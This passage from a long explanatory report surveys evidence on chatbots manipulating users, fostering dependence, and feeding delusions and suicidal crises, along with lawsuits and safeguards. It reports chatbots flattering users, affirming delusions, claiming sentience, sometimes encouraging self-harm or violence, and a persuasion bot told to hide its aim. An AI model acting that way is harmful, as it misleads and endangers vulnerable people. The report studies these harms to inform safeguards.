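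Some users sent messages Claude had written, then told it that they regretted doing so and that the words had not felt like their own. Some said they should have trusted their intuition. Signs of this kind of harmful action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, or about 720. Some of these people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret, apparently because they still held the belief.

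### What a transcript leaves out

These counts probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a person asked for one script or had stopped writing their own messages. OpenAI has similarly said that risk is hard to detect because the signs can be spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary conversation.

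The ratings of potential can also overstate the harm. Someone who finds it hard to put feelings into words may get a message from Claude that expresses them better than they could. A partner whom Claude calls abusive may in fact be abusive. The transcript contains the request and the reply but not the partner's behaviour, so neither a person nor a model can tell from it whether the advice was right.

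### Users liked these conversations, at least at first

Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only where users had apparently acted against their values or accepted value judgements that weren't their own, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

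This fits the experiments on flattery, in which people preferred the adviser who took their side. But the ratings don't prove that users wanted to hand over their judgement, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that asked them what they thought.

Training on such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested a preference model (the reward model used in preference training) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and picked the replies that the preference model scored highest. Choosing these replies neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test can't rule out a small effect.

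In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential also became more common over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time. The researchers do not attribute the increase to these models, because it happened gradually over several months. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, since the rates also rose within those topics.

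Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models alone could also raise the share of rated conversations that are worrying. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 500 in which users complain about simple mistakes. If a new model halves the complaints, the total falls to 750 and the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though there are still only 50 worrying conversations.

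### OpenAI's figures, and why the rates can't be compared

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies them to the 800 million weekly users the company claimed that month.

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
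| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

ChatGPT has so many users that these small percentages amount to a great many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and Claude's rates would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. These figures don't show that a chatbot caused anyone's distress, since some people in such a large group would have suicidal thoughts anyway.

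OpenAI warns that its methods produce false alarms. These matter most when the thing being measured is rare. If 5 users in 10,000 were attached to ChatGPT to a worrying degree, a detector that caught nine-tenths of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag about 14.5 users in 10,000. That is close to the published 0.15%, but more than two-thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. A detector that missed many cases would instead make the estimate too low.

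Claude's one conversation in 300 and ChatGPT's 0.15% of users don't show that Claude's users are worse off, because rates per conversation, per message and per user measure different things. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, with ten messages in each. If two people each have one conversation with three worrying messages, that is 0.2% of users, 0.02% of conversations and 0.006% of messages. If instead one person sends five worrying messages in every conversation, the rate falls to 0.1% of users but rises to 0.1% of conversations and 0.05% of messages. The two companies also looked for different things. Anthropic's category of vulnerability, for example, includes bereavement and money troubles.

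A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. If 0.15% of a fixed group of users show signs of attachment each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. A total near the low end would suggest lasting dependence in a few users, while one near the high end would suggest brief episodes in many.

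Later reports mostly reuse these rates or measure something else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates a figure of 1.35 million people a week for suicidal planning by applying the 2025 rate to 900 million users, which assumes the rate has not changed. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* includes newer company results, but they measure how OpenAI's models respond in tests, not how many users show signs of trouble.

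### How many people use chatbots for company and advice?

Surveys can cover every chatbot at once and include people who don't use any. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 adults similar questions, and 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support. The adult figures below come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

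| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% | 27% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Advice is a far more common use than companionship at every age. But the totals depend heavily on the question. The British survey by Kirk and colleagues got its figure of a third of adults by combining several uses in one question. People may also not see themselves as seeking support. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei's idea of "relational drift", in which someone starts using a chatbot for work or other tasks and gradually begins to talk about their life.

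OpenAI's figures on teenagers are more reassuring. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that fewer than 2% of teenage users talked to ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. But an average of under 15 minutes a day can hide heavy use by a few. If 2% of teenagers used it for three hours every day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, though the same teenagers may also use it for companionship.

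### Who is at higher risk?

Some groups, including young adults and Black teenagers, use chatbots for support more than others. In Pew Research Center's breakdown, 21% of Black teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. Parents may not know about this use. Only 51% thought their teenager used chatbots at all, and just 18% were comfortable with their teenager using one for emotional support. These figures indicate who would encounter a harmful chatbot most often, but they don't measure who would be hurt most by it. A teenager who has no other source of support might gain more from the same conversation than one who has a therapist.

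The transcripts provide more direct evidence of risk. Sharma and colleagues generally found more disempowerment potential, and more signs of actual distortion, when users' vulnerability, attachment, reliance or deference to the AI was more severe. Part of this link may come from how the transcripts were rated. A user who keeps asking "what should I do?" may be rated higher on both reliance and action distortion, so the two would rise together even if reliance made nobody easier to mislead.

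The transcripts also suggest that dependence isn't limited to people who are alone. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from users whose other support had collapsed. Most came from users who had some support but felt it fell short, and a few came from users who had plenty.

Heavy users also differed from other users in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but their difficulties may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

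The higher risk to children and teenagers is mostly presumed. The presumption is reasonable because they have less experience of relationships and of judging advice, but the month-long British trial of attachment recruited only adults, so it cannot show whether the same chatbot would affect a 14-year-old more. Older people who live alone are also often presumed to be at risk, but few people over 65 use chatbots for company, and loneliness declined among the older people in the New York pilot.

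Evidence is scarcest for people who are mentally ill, partly because researchers such as Sabour and colleagues exclude them from experiments to protect them. A person who already has delusions may well be more likely to believe a chatbot that confirms them, but Mills Rodrigo notes anecdotal evidence that people with no earlier mental health condition have also developed delusions.

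## Can chatbots contribute to delusions, self-harm and suicide?

Researchers can't ethically give a suicidal or delusional person a chatbot that might make them worse, so the evidence on the most serious harms comes from lawsuits, chat logs, hospital records, surveys and simulated users. This evidence is weaker than that from the randomised trials of persuasion and loneliness. Its strength also depends on whether the claim is that a chatbot triggered a crisis in someone who was well, worsened a crisis that had already begun, or failed to interrupt one.

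### Four cases that led to lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, she alleged that the chatbot had posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and had made her son dependent on it. Character.AI and its business partner Google settled in January 2026, so no court decided what caused his death. Character.AI had already stopped minors from having open-ended chats.

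Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's account that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. ChatGPT also directed him to help more than 100 times, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer called OpenAI's response "disturbing". The logs in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check whether either side has quoted them fairly.

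Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. He died by suicide that October. He had no documented history of mental health problems, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*. His family alleges that Gemini acted as his wife, sent him on "missions" to obtain a robot body for it, told him that federal agents were watching him, and finally presented death as a way to join it. They also allege that Google's systems never detected the danger and that no employee stepped in. Google told CBS News that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times" (*Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*). Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next.

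Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for the two estates allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* notes that he had also been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. OpenAI tried to have one of the two lawsuits dismissed because it overlapped with the other. A judge refused in April 2026 but did not rule on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

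### How a conversation could feed a delusion

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse alongside heavy chatbot use. Psychotic symptoms can include delusions, which are fixed beliefs held despite evidence against them, as well as hallucinations and disorganised thinking. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and that some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" because most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms.

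*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions grow when a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts. Suppose a man who has hardly slept tells a chatbot that a car's number plate seemed to contain a message for him. The chatbot agrees that this is striking and suggests what the message might mean. When he reports another number plate, the model's input still includes the earlier exchange, so it fits the new plate into the same story. If the product has a memory, the story can continue the next day in a new conversation. Meanwhile, because the chatbot is more sympathetic, he may talk less to friends who would tell him that the number plates mean nothing.

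*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separates the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot, and the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to keep delusional content going. Flattery may therefore not be the most important part of this process. If so, even a model that rarely flatters people could sustain a delusion once an early reply had endorsed it.

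*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even a perfectly rational user could be drawn into a delusion. A simpler calculation shows how repeated agreement can mislead someone who thinks it is evidence. Suppose the man gives his theory a 1% chance of being true, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds. They start at 1 to 99, and after ten agreements they are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, he should still think the chance is 1%.

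### Case reports and chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but no history of psychosis. While badly short of sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him. She recovered with medication and went home after a week.

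Three months later the delusions returned. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her ADHD stimulant, and she had slept little while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Sleep loss and medication may have been enough to cause the first episode too. But Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the first delusions, rather than merely featuring in them as a television might.

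Other case reports also involve several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs or other substances had brought on his mania. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages for him before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot might have made his psychosis harder to treat, but it probably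 didn't start it.

Chat logs provide a better record than a patient's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample themselves. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

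Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusions. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it isn't clear how unusual these conversations were. In Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Moore said that chatbots seem to encourage, "or at least play a role in", delusional spirals. The study can support only the more cautious claim, that chatbots play a role.

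### What hospital records show

Hospital records include patients who would never contact a journalist or join a support group. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their condition or feel less lonely.

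In a larger study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, Zachary Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases of AI psychosis among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026 (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). The chatbot rarely brought on new symptoms. In 64% of the cases, it amplified symptoms the patient already had, and in 21% it was the subject of the delusion.

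The 0.013% rate doesn't measure the risk to someone with psychosis who uses a chatbot, because most of the 215,712 patients presumably did not have psychosis, and the search could find a case only if a clinician had written down the chatbot use. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also reports 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with AI were neutral. It reports 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, so a delusion about ChatGPT is not evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

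Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they want to make sense of strange new experiences. They may also be younger, and young people use chatbots more.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up a little over half of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. The difference is consistent with harm from GPT-4o's sycophancy, but by then many more people were using chatbots, and clinicians were more likely to ask about them.

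### How chatbots answer simulated patients

Researchers can test how chatbots respond to delusions without endangering anyone by writing the patient's side of the conversation. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study in which psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. All three versions they tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic statements. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 did better than the free product. This matters because people at risk of psychosis may be less able to pay for the better model.

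Testing whether a chatbot will start reinforcing a user's delusion over time takes more than one reply. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a test of nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The simulated users combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six intentions. In an earlier version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), one simulated user told the AI that only it would tell them the truth, and another was considering confronting the people they suspected. The chatbots sometimes reinforced the harmful patterns.

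In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a growing delusion. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. Fixed messages make the models easy to compare, but the simulated user continues towards psychosis even if a model says the right thing. *AI Psychosis* (2026) uses more responsive simulated users, based on people's Reddit posts, but warns that less delusional language is not evidence of weaker delusions.

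Chatbots can also fail to offer help in a crisis. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, gave ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases it offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource, according to Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Oregon has an incentive to choose an unflattering figure, but other researchers could repeat the test. Counting referrals would also miss what went wrong for Gavalas, if Google's and his family's accounts of the conversations are both right.

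### Why causation is hard to establish

As with loneliness, it is hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use causes distress or results from it. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used AI, 22% of people at elevated risk of psychosis used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. But people who had never used AI had about the same average risk score as people who had. The heavy users with unusual beliefs may have turned to chatbots because they wanted to discuss those beliefs.

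The same problem affects research on depression. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Malay Mail (2026) reports that people who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. But it is unclear whether the depression or the AI use came first. The randomised trials of everyday chatbot use avoid this problem, but they lasted only weeks and were too small to detect an effect on outcomes as rare as psychosis or suicide.

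Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, call the link between chatbot use and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem and are studying chat logs with Stanford, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated logs could show whether strange beliefs appeared before or after someone began using a chatbot heavily. Even that may not show whether the chatbot caused the illness, because early psychosis can make someone withdraw from friends and spend more time online before they mention any strange belief. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects companies to argue that excessive use was a symptom of the illness.

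The cases the public hears about are also a poor sample, because lawyers choose those they might win and journalists choose those that make a story. With so many users, some tragedies would follow chatbot use by coincidence. Suppose ChatGPT had 800 million users and, if it had no effect on them, 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year. Of those 80,000 deaths, some would come soon after a conversation with ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 800 more deaths a year, which would be almost impossible to detect in the total.

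### When chatbots help

Some evidence suggests that chatbots designed for therapy can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which a generative chatbot reduced symptoms significantly compared with a waiting list. This is evidence that talking to a chatbot about mental illness is not harmful in itself. But the trial compared the chatbot with no immediate treatment, and the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots or to people with psychosis. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, told Aarhus University that he was not impressed by the trials so far.

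Most young Americans who use AI for mental health advice find it helpful, according to AJMC (2025). This is weak evidence that the advice is good, since most people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative chatbots also called them helpful. Still, an adolescent who would otherwise tell nobody about their problems may benefit from an imperfect chatbot that suggests telling a parent.

Some people may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call a crisis line. Such cases don't lead to lawsuits and may never appear in a medical record, so collections of harmful cases can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. People who believe a chatbot kept them from harming themselves may be right, but they can't be certain what they would have done without it, and bereaved families can't be certain what the person they lost would have done.

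### Triggering, worsening and failing to interrupt

The claim that chatbots can worsen delusions has the best support. In the logs, chatbots affirm and elaborate on delusions. Clinicians in two countries have judged that this made patients worse, and tests with simulated users have reproduced some of the behaviour. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

There is much less evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no vulnerability to it. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin considers this unproven in a review of 20 media reports, which Știrile ProTV describes in *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. Ms A had several other risk factors, and the Vanderbilt team rarely judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms. But vulnerability doesn't rule out a chatbot as a trigger. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* explains that psychosis often starts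 when a strong drug, a bereavement or something similar affects someone already vulnerable. Many people with early signs never become psychotic, so a chatbot could be what triggers psychosis in some of them.

The easiest claim to establish is that chatbots sometimes fail to interrupt a crisis, because anyone can send a test message and read the reply. Concluding that such a failure contributed to a death also requires believing that a better reply would have changed what the person did. That is plausible for someone who was undecided and would have called a hotline, but less plausible for someone who had already ignored many referrals.

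The evidence that chatbots make things worse is weaker for suicide than for delusions. In Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots sometimes encouraged self-harm, and the lawsuits may reveal more such conversations. But even if a jury accepted everything a family alleges about what a chatbot wrote, it could still be unsure whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

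## Which safeguards reduce manipulation and dependence?

Developers can change how they train and test a model, deployers can limit what it does in a product, and either can warn users about it. Much of the evidence for these safeguards concerns what the model writes. Fewer guilt-tripping messages are an improvement, but only studies of people can show whether users are less misled or less dependent as a result.

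### Changing what the model learns

Training on immediate approval can teach a model to flatter, so one remedy is to reward it for later outcomes instead. A developer could ask people a week after a conversation whether the advice had helped, and train the model on their answers. But few people would reply, and it would be hard to work out which of many messages had helped. Waiting also doesn't correct a false belief. Most of the Claude users who had apparently acted on a false belief expressed no regret, so they might still have rated the conversation highly a week later.

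Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave and train it to follow the description. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the company aims to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep people in the product when that does them no good. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the rules, including a commitment not to let the company's models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

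OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the deployer's instructions, and the user's. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which its *Model Release Notes* describe as discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In principle, a companion app built on an OpenAI model cannot switch this off in its system prompt.

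The rules give less protection against a sales pitch. If Maria's pharmacy tells the model to recommend the branded tablet, the model should normally follow the instruction, because the pharmacy has more authority than Maria. The model would have to judge when selling had become manipulation. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's test of whether a feeling fits the situation. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. This standard is sensible but hard to apply during a conversation.

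In the October 2025 post that gave weekly rates of distress among users, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80% in ordinary use. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 97% of replies passed its automated grading, up from 50% before the update. These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model and graded the replies. The figures also don't show whether anyone became less dependent on ChatGPT.

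OpenAI made a smaller change in March 2026, when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These resemble the companion Jessie's hint that there was one more thing to say, which kept people talking after they had said goodbye. Using fewer teasers may well shorten conversations that people were ready to end, though the company gave no figures.

Two safeguards described earlier are better evidence that changing a model's behaviour can protect people. One was an instruction that GPT-4o use only accurate arguments, and the other was a mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Both experiments tested older models and changed the instructions, not the training. But they measured what people believed or learned, and both safeguards worked without anyone having to notice a warning.

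### Tests before release

A developer can check for manipulative behaviour before release by sending a model prompts that invite it. The DarkBench benchmark does this for behaviours such as flattering the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human feelings and slipping unrequested changes into a text. These behaviours appeared in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). Because the prompts are designed to provoke such behaviour, this figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The benchmark is more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts.

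A good score doesn't guarantee safety. Gemini 3 Pro was not reliably more persuasive when it used cues more often, so a model that uses few cues could still have a large influence. Standard tests also mostly missed the chatbot that behaved badly only with susceptible simulated users. To catch this behavior, developers have to test with such users in conversations that run for many turns.

Google DeepMind has made manipulation part of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tests for this with trials like the nine Gemini studies, and has released the materials so that others can run the trials. King also reports that success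 in one domain did not predict success in another, so a developer can't assume that test results on persuasion about investments also hold for health.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, and left the issue to its usage policies and the Model Spec. Under that version, a model's persuasiveness would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

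There is a reasonable case for this, since the harm depends heavily on who deploys a model and for what purpose. A threshold for the largest models would also miss some of the danger, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. But a developer that doesn't measure an ability before release can't know when it has grown. Neither approach suits the most common complaints about companion chatbots, because a chatbot could make lonely people feel guilty for leaving, year after year, without approaching a threshold for severe harm.

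### Limits inside the product

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but it is easy to dismiss, and people tend to ignore warnings they see repeatedly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which varying a warning's appearance slowed this loss of attention but did not prevent it.

Less time on the app wouldn't prove that the reminders worked either, because someone who closes it might ring a friend or lie awake. A proper test would randomly give reminders to half of a group of heavy users, then compare the two halves' loneliness and time with other people several months later.

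Limits on relationship-seeking behaviour have somewhat better support. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder chatbots produced less attachment without detectable harm to emotional health. But because attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, a company that made a very friendly chatbot slightly less friendly might increase attachment by mistake. Users can also undo a company's choice if they can adjust the chatbot's warmth, as OpenAI allows in ChatGPT's settings.

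Cold chatbots can also hurt people, as the coldest one in that trial seems to have hurt some of those who said goodbye to it. Someone who has just admitted to thinking about suicide could take a scripted refusal as another rejection. Under the October 2025 rules, models should therefore acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. That month, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 Instant to calm such conversations and refer people to crisis services.

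Referrals to outside help are easy to count but may achieve little. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT gave Adam Raine many. A company usually can't see whether the person then contacts somebody, which is the outcome that matters, but it can at least check what its chatbot writes after the referral.

#### Age checks and parental controls

OpenAI now offers a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The company automatically places people in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The version has extra parental controls and features meant to encourage healthy use. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety controls* (2026) reports that the teen version must not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user.

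Estimating age avoids asking everyone for identification, but it requires software to infer people's ages from their accounts, and it makes mistakes. A system set to catch nearly every teenager will also misclassify more adults, who must then prove their age or accept a restricted product. Adjusting it to reduce those errors will give more teenagers the adult version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists age prediction among the remaining weaknesses, along with limits on what parents can monitor.

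Parental controls depend on parents knowing that their teenager uses a chatbot, and many may not know. More monitoring isn't always better. A 15-year-old who is being hurt at home may have told no one except a chatbot, and may stop confiding in it if a parent could find out.

Even a teenager who is placed in the right version may not get help in a crisis. In the Common Sense Media test that Oregon cites in its lawsuit, ChatGPT for Teens sometimes offered none. The test examined the product's replies, and no comparable trial has examined whether the teen version makes teenagers safer or less dependent.

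### Does it help to know that it's an AI?

The simplest warning tells people that they are talking to a machine, and some laws now require it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this warning on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

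The label alone made no meaningful difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without it and 13.1 with it. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they learned nothing from it, because 98 to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, realised they had been talking to an AI. A label might matter more on a phone call or in a social media feed, where it is less obvious who is speaking.

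Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw them argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign, but they did not leave early. But a dishonest campaign would not publish an instruction to hide its aim, so this safeguard needs someone who can inspect the system prompt and punish a false disclosure.

A general warning does not need the deployer's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants were told that AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some were also told which side the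 AI would take.

| Experiment | Warning | Change in the chatbot's influence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI-generated | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI-generated, with its aim and instructions | −6.8 |
| Orchinik and Rand, housing | AI may try to persuade | −1.8 |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 topics | AI may try to persuade | −3.2 (borderline) |
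| Orchinik and Rand, 15 topics | The same, with the side it will take | −3.5 |

Combining their results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%. This is a small change in points, because the chatbots moved people by only about 8 points without a warning. Still, a few sentences that anyone could print on a school handout or show in a browser had a measurable effect, without clearly reducing people's general trust in AI.

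However, less persuasion isn't always better. The chatbot in the British experiment was instructed to use facts and evidence, so some people who resisted it may have resisted a good argument. An ideal warning would weaken false claims much more than true ones, but neither experiment tested whether its warnings did this. A warning that also weakened GPT-4o's case against conspiracy theories would do some harm as well as good.

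### Why warnings about flattery do less

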